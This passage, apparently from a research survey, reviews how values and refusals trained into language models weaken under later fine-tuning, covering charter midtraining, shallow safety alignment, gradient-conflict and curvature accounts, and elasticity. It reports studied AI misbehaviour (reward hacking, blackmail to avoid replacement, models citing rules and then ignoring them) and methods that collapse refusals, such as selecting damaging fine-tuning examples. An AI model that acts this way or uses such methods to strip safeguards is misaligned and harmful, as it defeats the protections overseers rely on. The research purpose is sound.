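The percentages show how often the models used an omitted rule in problems that called for it. The programs never broke these rules, but training on them still made the models use the omitted rules less often, while their use of the demonstrated rules increased. This is possibly because the models learned a style of Python 4 from the examples that didn't include the omitted features. A developer who fine-tunes a model on only half of its constitution may therefore weaken the other half.

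### Rewards in place of example answers

Baines and colleagues also replaced the ambiguous example answers with reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments. This required a model that could already reason, so they calculated the weight changes from midtraining a base model and added them to the released assistant version, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents still made a clear difference in this model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference from the model without charter documents fell to 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason before answering, the documents gave it a moderate advantage at first, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning to narrow down the crews, then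 picked the cheapest anyway.

A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already earns a reward. Supervised examples give every model the same correct answers, whereas in reinforcement learning each model learns from its own attempts. In the ambiguous assignments, choosing by price earns the same reward as choosing by the charter, so the rewards don't correct a model that starts out leaning towards price. This model leaned that way before the dispatch training, choosing the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew even with the charter documents.

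In Python 4, reinforcement learning did somewhat better. A 31-billion-parameter model used the omitted rules more often as training went on, but its use of them levelled off near 20 percent, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70 percent.

### Compassion for animals after unrelated fine-tuning

The dispatch examples concerned the same choice as the documents, but later training on unrelated subjects can also weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that associated concern for animals with good AI assistants and good results. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and tested how well the models considered animals' interests in new situations.

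| Unrelated instruction examples | Documents about animals | Questions and answers about animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6 and then disappeared. Both models improved between the second and third rows without learning anything new about animals, so the scores must reflect general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The comparison was also unequal from the start, because the model with documents trained on 5.1 million relevant tokens and the other on about 0.2 million.

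In a separate experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not. The dispatch task showed the opposite pattern: supervised examples brought out the documents' effect and reinforcement learning hid it. The type of training algorithm alone therefore doesn't predict what survives. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their results also conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents kept much of their effect through post-training. They suspect the order of training explains the difference, since in the comparison above they added the documents to a finished assistant rather than a base model.

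### Why the results differ

Whether later training agrees with the documents explains more of the results than any other factor. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the later rewards favored the same behavior as the documents. When 2 percent of the answers in the training data opposed the documents, the documents kept a large advantage in the agent tests but lost nearly all of it in the dispatch task. The other 98 percent supported the documents in the agent experiment but were neutral in the dispatch task. According to Baines and colleagues, a study of constitutional midtraining by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) fits this pattern. It found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure or conflict after supervised fine-tuning.

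What a model learned in pretraining can also limit the effect of documents. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, in which a model passes tests by cheating, as an acceptable way to find flaws in those tests. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. The researchers hoped that it could then learn to cheat in reinforcement learning without becoming misaligned in other ways. Instead it became more misaligned than a model that wasn't trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Putting an instruction with a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the problem.

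Jose and Stastny also wrote documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical positions that the model had not previously associated with it. When the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it adopted those positions. They conclude that documents can predictably add a new association but do not easily replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This makes the dispatch results more discouraging, because the charter was fictional and there was no established association to replace.

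Kutasov and colleagues emphasize explanations, while Baines and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from worked cases. The kind of behaviour being trained may explain the difference. A model has read a great deal about honesty and blackmail, so an explanation can point it to behaviour it already knows. Pretraining does not prepare it for an invented rule, such as preferring the crew with more deferrals this quarter, so it may need to see the rule applied. No experiment has yet compared explanations with worked cases for both familiar and invented rules.

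The charter documents had no effect at any dose on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. They did affect larger models, but it is unclear how the effect changes with size above 4 billion. With 50 million tokens of documents and ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter documents added 43 points in the 12-billion model and 36 in the 27-billion one. These figures are rough, because each comes from one run and the 27-billion models without charter documents scored anywhere from 26 to 43 percent.

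O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found no simple relationship with model size either. Their documents introduced a new token that marks a special context in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful advice inside that context and tested them outside it. The documents reduced general misalignment from 41 to 17 percent in a model with 120 billion weights, but the method didn't work reliably in the 30-billion and 550-billion models of the same family.

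The difference between the documents and the test explains OpenAI's results fairly well, but the two can differ in format or in subject. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the format changed completely, from short chats to an agent reading a company's email, yet the effect was large. The subject remained similar, since the documents discussed how an AI system should regard its own replacement. Blackmail to avoid replacement was also one of the two chat tests in which OpenAI's two midtrained models differed, and the aligned documents helped there. Values may therefore carry over to a new format more readily than to a new subject.

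### Midtraining or all of pretraining?

Values might last better if training introduces them earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* while keeping the amount of value text fixed, which studies of safety data in pretraining had mostly not done. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the final phase, as the learning rate fell. Both then had identical fine-tuning on answers in the same reflective style.

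Including reflections throughout pretraining improved the model's adherence to the constitution and its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Including them only in the closing phase hardly improved adherence and did not improve the choices. On the dilemmas, the model did 19 percentage points better with the early start. The difference had been only about 4 points in a smaller model with a shorter training run, so small experiments may underestimate the value of starting early. The closing phase alone was at least as effective at making the model resist attempts to extract harmful answers.

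The early model was still trained on reflections in the closing phase, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect of early exposure alone would last. The advantage in the dilemmas also largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers instead of reflective ones. These models were too small for agent tests, so the researchers measured which of the listed options each model gave a higher probability.

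They then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse, but those that had read reflections from the start remained ahead on values. Reading reflections from the start did not clearly protect refusals. The assistants complied with about 2 percent of direct harmful requests before the chemistry training and between 20 and 60 percent afterwards.

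## Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies often build a homework tutor or meeting summarizer by fine-tuning a finished assistant on examples of that task. The model may refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards, even though the examples have nothing to do with such requests. Maini and colleagues used this effect to test how well their models' refusals lasted.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through a set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, the share of fully harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama-2. Training on another dataset,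 Dolly, raised the shares to 23.9 and 12.1 percent, respectively.

The Llama-2 runs followed the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra passes through the data did not always weaken them further. Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The researchers suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness, but they did not test either idea.

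### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and that the rest follows from them. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The base version of Llama-2 has had no safety training, but making its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. A base model has already learned from its training text how a refusal continues, so safety training only needs to make the opening likely.

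They then compared the next-token probabilities of the base and safety-trained models at each position in a harmful reply. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening at 0.9. The probability of the whole harmful reply then falls from 0.81 to 0.0009. If later training raises the opening's probability to 0.5, the probability of the whole reply rises to 0.45.

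Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to refuse later in a response. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to receive a penalty. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once an example has begun with a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so most of the gradient comes from the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction.

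The 2024 measurements are from Llama-2 and Gemma, which are now old models, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow.

Shallowness could explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. On ordinary requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns a very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Responses in many task datasets start directly with the answer, so their first tokens produce unusually large gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disturb the openings of refusals. This is consistent with how early the damage appeared when the model was trained on dialogue summaries. The attack success rate reached 22.1 percent after 10 steps and only 25.5 percent after a full run of more than 600 steps.

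They also tried a learning-rate warmup over the first 10 steps.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success before | After, without warmup | After, with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Warmup protected refusals during harmless fine-tuning, and the models learned their new tasks equally well with and without it. A 10-step warmup lowers the summed learning rate of a 600-step run by less than one percent, so the damage to refusals must have depended heavily on the size of the first few steps. Warmup did not protect refusals when the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers.

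Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, this more deeply aligned model had an attack success rate of only 2.1 percent. But it had also received extra safety training, so the deeper alignment may not be the only reason.

### Conflicting gradients

Another explanation is that a few unusual examples do most of the damage. If the model takes one small step on example a with learning rate η, the loss on example b changes by approximately

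change in loss on b ≈ −η · (∇L_a · ∇L_b)

Let b be a refusal. The step on a makes b more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposing directions, even if the text of a is harmless.

Refusals may be especially exposed to such conflicts because the gradients from different safety examples are so similar. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that these gradients lie in a low-dimensional space and push the model in almost the same direction. A harmless example whose gradient opposes one refusal will therefore tend to oppose most of them.

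The choice of harmless examples can affect refusals far more than their number does. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used gradients to estimate which harmless examples would weaken refusals most. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 66.5 percent of harmful requests after training on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked most damaging, compared with 13 percent after training on 100 random examples and 34.6 percent after training on the full dataset. After training on the examples ranked safest, it complied with 3.8 percent.

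Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether fine-tuning is safe without such conflicts. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both as released and after extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. The extra training brought the attack success rate to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples then raised it to between 60 and 86 percent. The highest rate, 85.7 percent, was in the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a similar effect, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca when the model had been taught to refuse through preference training.

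They then chose the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two rankings. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama 3.1.

| Safety training | Before | 100 random examples | Least conflict, ranking A | Least conflict, ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

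Refusals collapsed whichever examples the researchers chose, but the choice affected how badly. In five of the six comparisons, the examples with the least conflict did up to 29 points less damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

The second part of that conclusion is less well supported. Ranking A compares each example only with harmful data, and He and colleagues had already found that such a ranking sorts examples badly. In their tests on Alpaca, the examples it ranked lowest did slightly more damage than those it ranked highest. They got the 3.8 percent figure only after also comparing each example with safe answers. The samples labelled as having the least conflict may therefore have contained a lot of conflict.

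The training in these experiments was also fairly aggressive. The learning rate was 0.00005, two and a half times the recommended rate in the 2023 Llama-2 experiments, and there was little data to average over. In the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, accuracy on the academic test MMLU fell from 66.5 to 52.5 percent, losing about a third of its lead over random guessing. In the corresponding Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 70.9 percent, while attack success rose from 0 to 72.4 percent. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence than the Llama result that refusals are more fragile than other abilities.

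### A path that bends towards refusals

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient conflict is not the whole explanation. Removing the conflicting part of each update at the start of fine-tuning would not be enough to protect refusals, they argue, because fine-tuning can start at a right angle to every direction that matters for safety and still curve towards those directions. (This is a different group from the Springer and colleagues who studied overtraining.)

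Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, even though we would expect random weight updates to leave them intact. Suppose refusals depend on 10 directions in a model with 8 billion weights. A random update would have only about a billionth of its squared length in those directions. So either the fine-tuning updates aren't random, or their relation to the safety directions changes during training.

Let F be the Fisher information for the model's answers to safety-related prompts. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a weight change lying in the d most sensitive directions, and let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The theory requires three conditions at the start of fine-tuning:

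- Safety depends on few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
- Fine-tuning starts almost perpendicular to them, so the length of Pg is at most ε.
- The fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. Moving along g changes g itself, at a rate given by the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss times g. The part of this change in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

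The first theorem gives the cost of entering the sensitive directions. Damage here means the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal safe answers. For a weight change Δ,

damage ≥ ½ · ‖F^½ P Δ‖² − a term of order ‖Δ‖³

If Δ moves a distance δ along the sensitive directions, the first part is at least ½λδ². This is the curvature formula for forgetting, applied to safety.

The second theorem says how quickly fine-tuning enters those directions:

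‖F^½ P Δ(t)‖ ≥ ½γt² − a term of order εt − a term of order t³

Time t is the summed learning rate. If the small correction terms are ignored, putting this into the first theorem gives

damage ≥ γ²t⁴ / 8

so doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let x be a weight that is irrelevant to safety and y a sensitive weight, with damage to safety equal to 50y². Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.1xy. At first the loss slopes only along x, so training changes only x. But as x grows, the term 0.1xy makes the loss slope along y too, and training pushes y below zero. After time t, x is about t and y is about −0.05t². The damage is therefore 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2, so doubling the time multiplies it by sixteen. If the first gradient had pointed partly along y, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling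 the time would have multiplied the damage by only four.

The proofs assume that the model initially gives exactly the ideal answers to safety prompts, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. They also assume a smooth loss and infinitely small steps, without Adam or batch noise, and they cover only a short initial period of unspecified length. If safety training instead stopped at a point where helpfulness and safety conflict, fine-tuning can start to damage safety immediately.

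The step that combines the theorems also has a gap. The first theorem subtracts a term of order t³, which for very small t is larger than anything of order t⁴. This matters because the low-damage valley can bend too. In the two-weight model, changing the damage to 50(y + 0.05x²)² leaves all three conditions true at the start, with the same γ. But the path now runs almost exactly along the valley floor, and at t = 2 the damage is about 0.0002 instead of 2.0. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee fourth-power growth unless the valley is also nearly straight. The appendix on rotating safety directions adds a limit on how fast they turn, but it keeps the same t³ term.

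Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their account. They first estimated the Fisher information in separate parts of two small models, using gradients from 100 safe answers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. With 100 gradients, at most 100 eigenvalues can be nonzero, however many directions matter, so only the steep decline among those 100 is evidence that the information is concentrated in a few directions.

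They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was clearly larger for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful answers than for ordinary data. However, it did not distinguish a harmful selection of Alpaca examples from ordinary data, and it had no clear relation to harm when they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

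The grouping of the datasets was also imperfect. Training on school mathematics raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the 3.78 for risky financial advice. More importantly, the researchers calculated the overlap from the finished weight change, so it can't show whether training moved towards the sensitive directions from the first step or turned towards them later. They did not measure γ or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

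Other evidence fits the theory poorly. Fourth-power growth starts slowly and then accelerates, but most of the damage in the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues came in the first 10 steps. This alone doesn't refute the theory, because the attack success rate is a different measure from damage in log-probability and can rise abruptly when refusal and compliance are almost equally likely. The effect of warmup is harder to reconcile with the theory, because warmup removed most of the damage but hardly changed the summed learning rate, which is the theory's measure of time.

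### From recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues locate the problem near the network's output. In their account, a model learns to recognise harmful material during pretraining, and safety training connects that recognition to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this connection, which they call output routing, but leaves the recognition mostly intact.

They first measured curvature. For each weight matrix, they calculated gradients on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, used them to estimate the Fisher information, and took the estimate's largest eigenvalue as the sharpness. They did the same with science questions paired with correct answers. In the released model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49 percent of the measured curvature for safety and 27 percent for science. Both estimates used the same number of examples, so this comparison avoids the problem with the 100 gradients.

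After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness for safety rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's output module, the matrix that writes the layer's result back into the activations. The sharpness for science rose only 1.2-fold there. In the middle layers, the sharpness for safety fell.

To examine how the model reaches its first word, they next applied the network's final output step to the activations after every layer. This gives a rough idea of which words score highest at each layer. They then calculated a refusal margin per layer, the score of the strongest refusal word minus that of the strongest compliant word. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

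They followed this with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another to find out where a difference in behaviour arises. The test had four steps:

1. Give the same harmful request to the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned copy.
2. Save the safety-trained model's activations after one layer, at the position where the reply begins.
3. Put them in place of the fine-tuned model's activations at the same point, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
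4. Calculate how much of the difference in refusal margin has disappeared.

If the margin is 6 in the safety-trained model and −4 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to 5.69 restores 96.9 percent of the difference. Patches in later layers restored more, and a patch after the last layer restored exactly 96.9 percent. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one, turned a positive margin negative.

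The 96.9 percent figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Only a rescaling and the conversion into word scores follow the last layer, so replacing all the activations there replaces nearly everything that determines the first word. That patch would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred. The smaller effect of earlier patches is better evidence, because it suggests that later computation in the fine-tuned model still pushes towards compliance. Swapping only the last layer's weights between the two models would test the claim more directly.

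*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some independent support for treating a model's recognition of harm as separate from its refusal. The study inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a reply. Linear probes on the activations there could tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and their accuracy improved the further the reply had gone. A model can therefore hold information about harm while it continues to write harmful text. The models in that test still had their safety training intact. For fine-tuned models, the evidence from Guo and colleagues includes the finding that a few safety examples bring refusals back.

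### Are safety-trained models sharp or flat?

The two geometric accounts seem to contradict each other. Springer and colleagues describe safety as lying in sharply curved directions, but Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the sharpness for safety about a hundredfold in most layers.

Springer and colleagues compare directions within one model, while Guo and colleagues compare the same model before and after extra safety training. If the curvatures in three directions fall from 1,000, 10 and 10 to 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the model has become a hundred times flatter, but the first direction is still a hundred times more curved than the others. Guo and colleagues also started from a released assistant that already refused most harmful requests, so their comparison doesn't show whether safety training as a whole makes a base model flatter.

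The two papers also use slightly different quantities. The theory by Springer and colleagues averages over answers the model itself would give, while Guo and colleagues use gradients on fixed refusals. Those gradients shrink as the model learns the refusals. Suppose a model refuses with probability p and a single weight sets the log-odds of refusing. The gradient of log p is 1 − p, so the estimate from fixed refusals is its square, (1 − p)², while the theoretical Fisher information is p(1 − p).

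| Probability of refusing | Estimate from fixed refusals | Theoretical Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.83 | 0.0289 | 0.1411 |

As p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the estimate falls a hundredfold, but the theoretical value falls only about fivefold. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.83, the estimate rises almost twelvefold and the theoretical value threefold. The changes Guo and colleagues report are about as large as those in the middle column, so much of both the fall and the rise could come from the model fitting the refusals better and then worse. Their 100 test refusals also came from the dataset used for the extra safety training, which makes a close fit likely.

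The smaller change for science questions is also consistent with this explanation, since the Llama model's accuracy on them fell only from 90.9 to 77.4 percent. But a worse fit alone should raise the estimate throughout the network, and the estimate fell in the middle layers. Something specific seems to happen near the output, although the rise in sharpness there may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it.

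The accounts disagree about what happens during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues say the weights move into directions that were already steep, while Guo and colleagues say a flattened region becomes steep again near the output. Measuring at every step would help decide between them, particularly in the 100-example runs, which last only about 25 steps. If gradient conflict is responsible, the first update should already point partly into the sensitive directions. If the path instead bends into those directions, its overlap with them should start near zero and grow with the square of the summed learning rate. If renewed sharpness causes the loss of refusals, it should appear before the refusal margin falls, including when researchers calculate sharpness from the model's own answers.

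## Whether earlier training is erased or only overridden

A model that has stopped refusing may have lost whatever produced its refusals, or it may still have it and no longer use it. If the refusals were only overridden, a developer can restore them with little effort, but further training can also bring back unwanted behavior that was only overridden.

### Telling the two apart

A linear probe can show that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but not that this recognition could still lead to a refusal. Activation patching tests that second step by copying a middle layer's activations from the earlier model into the fine-tuned one. If refusals return, the later layers must still be able to turn those activations into refusals, but the fine-tuned model may no longer be able to produce such activations itself. If both tests succeed at the same layer, they are better evidence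 than either alone that the earlier training was overridden and not erased. Even then, the probe may read the information in a form that the later layers don't use.

Measuring how quickly a model relearns a behaviour tests the whole path that produces it. The test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour, such as one of the filtered models in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

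### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues argued that fine-tuning usually leaves existing abilities intact and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

In one experiment, small transformers learned to count letters in strings. During pretraining, they almost always counted a's. They were then fine-tuned to count b's. In the strictest version, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer either by learning to count b's or by counting a's as before and adding one.

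The models seemed to take the shortcut. They lost the ability to report the number of a's, but deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored it and made them worse at the new task. Deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a network to count, so the ability must have survived. Linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. When retrained on the original task, the models returned to perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates.

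Jain and colleagues then trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists. They fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing twists, and later trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a model that had never seen a twist, because both started at the same level.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
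|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then trained away | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from very few stories. However, all six versions with suppressed twists were ahead of the comparison model after both 30 and 300 steps.

Fine-tuning used learning rates of a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At the higher rate, probes recovered less of the old counting ability in models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining. The finding that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper over an existing ability therefore applies to gentle fine-tuning, and more aggressive training may change the ability itself.

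### Bringing refusals back

Guo and colleagues tested how easily refusals return after harmless fine-tuning. In Llama and Qwen models whose refusals had collapsed after 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples reduced the attack success rate to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

This fits the idea that the refusals were only overridden, but the experiment had no comparison model that had never learned to refuse. Without one, it can't rule out that a few examples might teach any capable model to refuse. The recovered models may also have learned to refuse too broadly, which the academic tests used after recovery might not reveal. Most scores on those tests changed little, but two models fell by 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

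Guo and colleagues also made each reply begin with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which leaves the weights unchanged. This cut the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the one with 10,000. They conclude that the model's representations of harm survived, because the phrase itself contains no new information about safety.

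The phrase's effect alone can't show that safety training survived, though, because in the earlier tests on Llama-2, a base model without any safety training also continued a refusal that had been started for it. A comparison of the two Llama models is more informative, since the same phrase removed 96 percent of the successful attacks in the model with more safety training and 59 percent in the other. Some effect of the extra training therefore seems to have survived, although the model with more safety training was also less damaged to begin with, which may account for part of the gap.

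### Rules that a model states but doesn't follow

The dispatch models trained by Baines and colleagues show a similar gap between what they know and what they do. After fine-tuning in which 2 percent of the examples favoured profit, a model previously trained on the charter documents usually chose the cheapest crew. But in chat, it recalled the charter's clauses and said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as the model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples.

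The fine-tuning used LoRA, which adds new weights and leaves the midtrained ones unchanged, so it couldn't have erased the charter from the midtrained weights. Removing the added weights would return the model exactly to its earlier state. The added weights changed how the model chose crews but hardly affected how it talked about choosing them.

It is less clear how much of the charter the model can still apply. Some models quoted it in their reasoning and then chose by price, and Baines and colleagues could not tell whether these models had lost some of the rules or retained them without applying them. The researchers also did not test whether a few examples favouring the charter would make the models follow it again, a test Guo and colleagues ran for refusals.

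By the same standard, it is unclear whether compassion for animals was erased or only overridden. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, but two models with equal scores may still relearn compassion at different speeds.

### The compression argument for elasticity

If fine-tuning leaves much of pretraining in place, further fine-tuning might let the older behaviour resurface. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They derive it from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it:

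1. A good predictor can store text in few bits. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its training loss in different units, so lowering the loss shortens the code.
2. A model has limited capacity. Ji and colleagues picture possible texts as a branching tree and assume that the model stores the probabilities only down to a certain depth, which increases with its size.
3. When a model compresses several datasets together, the stored probabilities are averages weighted by the size of each dataset. Pretraining text therefore dominates the much smaller alignment data.
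4. Now add a third, still smaller dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning. If the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, the theorem says that compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast.

They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the size of each dataset corresponding to the stiffness of its spring. The same force stretches both springs, but the less stiff one stretches further.

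A small calculation shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose pretraining contains 1,000 replies that comply with some request, and alignment adds 10 that refuse it. A compressor trained on all of them gives refusal a probability of 10/1,010. If later data adds 10 more compliant replies, the code for a refusal grows by 0.014 bits and the code for compliance shrinks by 0.00014 bits. The code length changes a hundred times as much for the alignment data as for the pretraining data, and k is 100.

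But the example also shows a weakness in the argument. This compressor refuses only 1 percent of the time, whereas a real assistant almost always refuses after safety training. The theory treats the model as though it had trained on all the data together, so training order has no effect. In practice, alignment data comes later and can change behaviour out of proportion to its volume.

The example and the theorem also differ in direction, since compliance takes slightly fewer bits to encode in the example, while compression of both datasets gets worse in the theorem. The theorem depends on the assumption that the probability of texts follows a Pareto law, with a few very common texts and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

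### Do models really spring back?

Ji and colleagues tested for resistance to alignment by fine-tuning Llama models and saving three successive checkpoints. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.167 when the last checkpoint trained on answers from the first, and 0.235 in the other direction. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

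None of these checkpoints was the pretrained model, so the result mainly shows that going back one stage is easier than going forward. A later checkpoint may predict an earlier one's answers more easily because it has already passed through that state. The answers of earlier checkpoints could also be easier to predict in general.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for rebound, the tendency of more thoroughly aligned models to revert faster. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others, though the decline later slowed. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews.

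The fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama checkpoints come from a single run, so their learning rates may also have differed, as they did in the work on overtraining.

A pull towards a fixed resting point explains why a model that starts further away falls faster, but not why it ends up lower. Moreover, the unsafe answers taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment can't separate a return to pretraining from ordinary learning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples whose target answers diverge most from the aligned model's predictions cause more reversion, which suggests that reversion depends at least partly on the data.

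### A trace that behaviour doesn't show

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the change in a model's alignment into two parts, one that depends on the new data and one, the rebound, that depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, with one-token replies and no interaction between different tokens, the rebound is proportional to

−s · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σ bⱼ²

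Here s is the probability of an aligned reply, aᵢ is the share of aligned replies that take form i, and bⱼ is the share of other replies that take form j. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time and spreads its other replies evenly over 100 forms. If it always uses the same refusal, the expression is about −0.90. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the expression is about −0.09. Refusals that always take the same form should therefore be easier to train away.

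Huang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Models trained on one fixed refusal sentence became less safe than models trained on varied refusals, and lost safety faster when compared at the same safety level. This also happened when the later training data was Alpaca, which isn't about safety.

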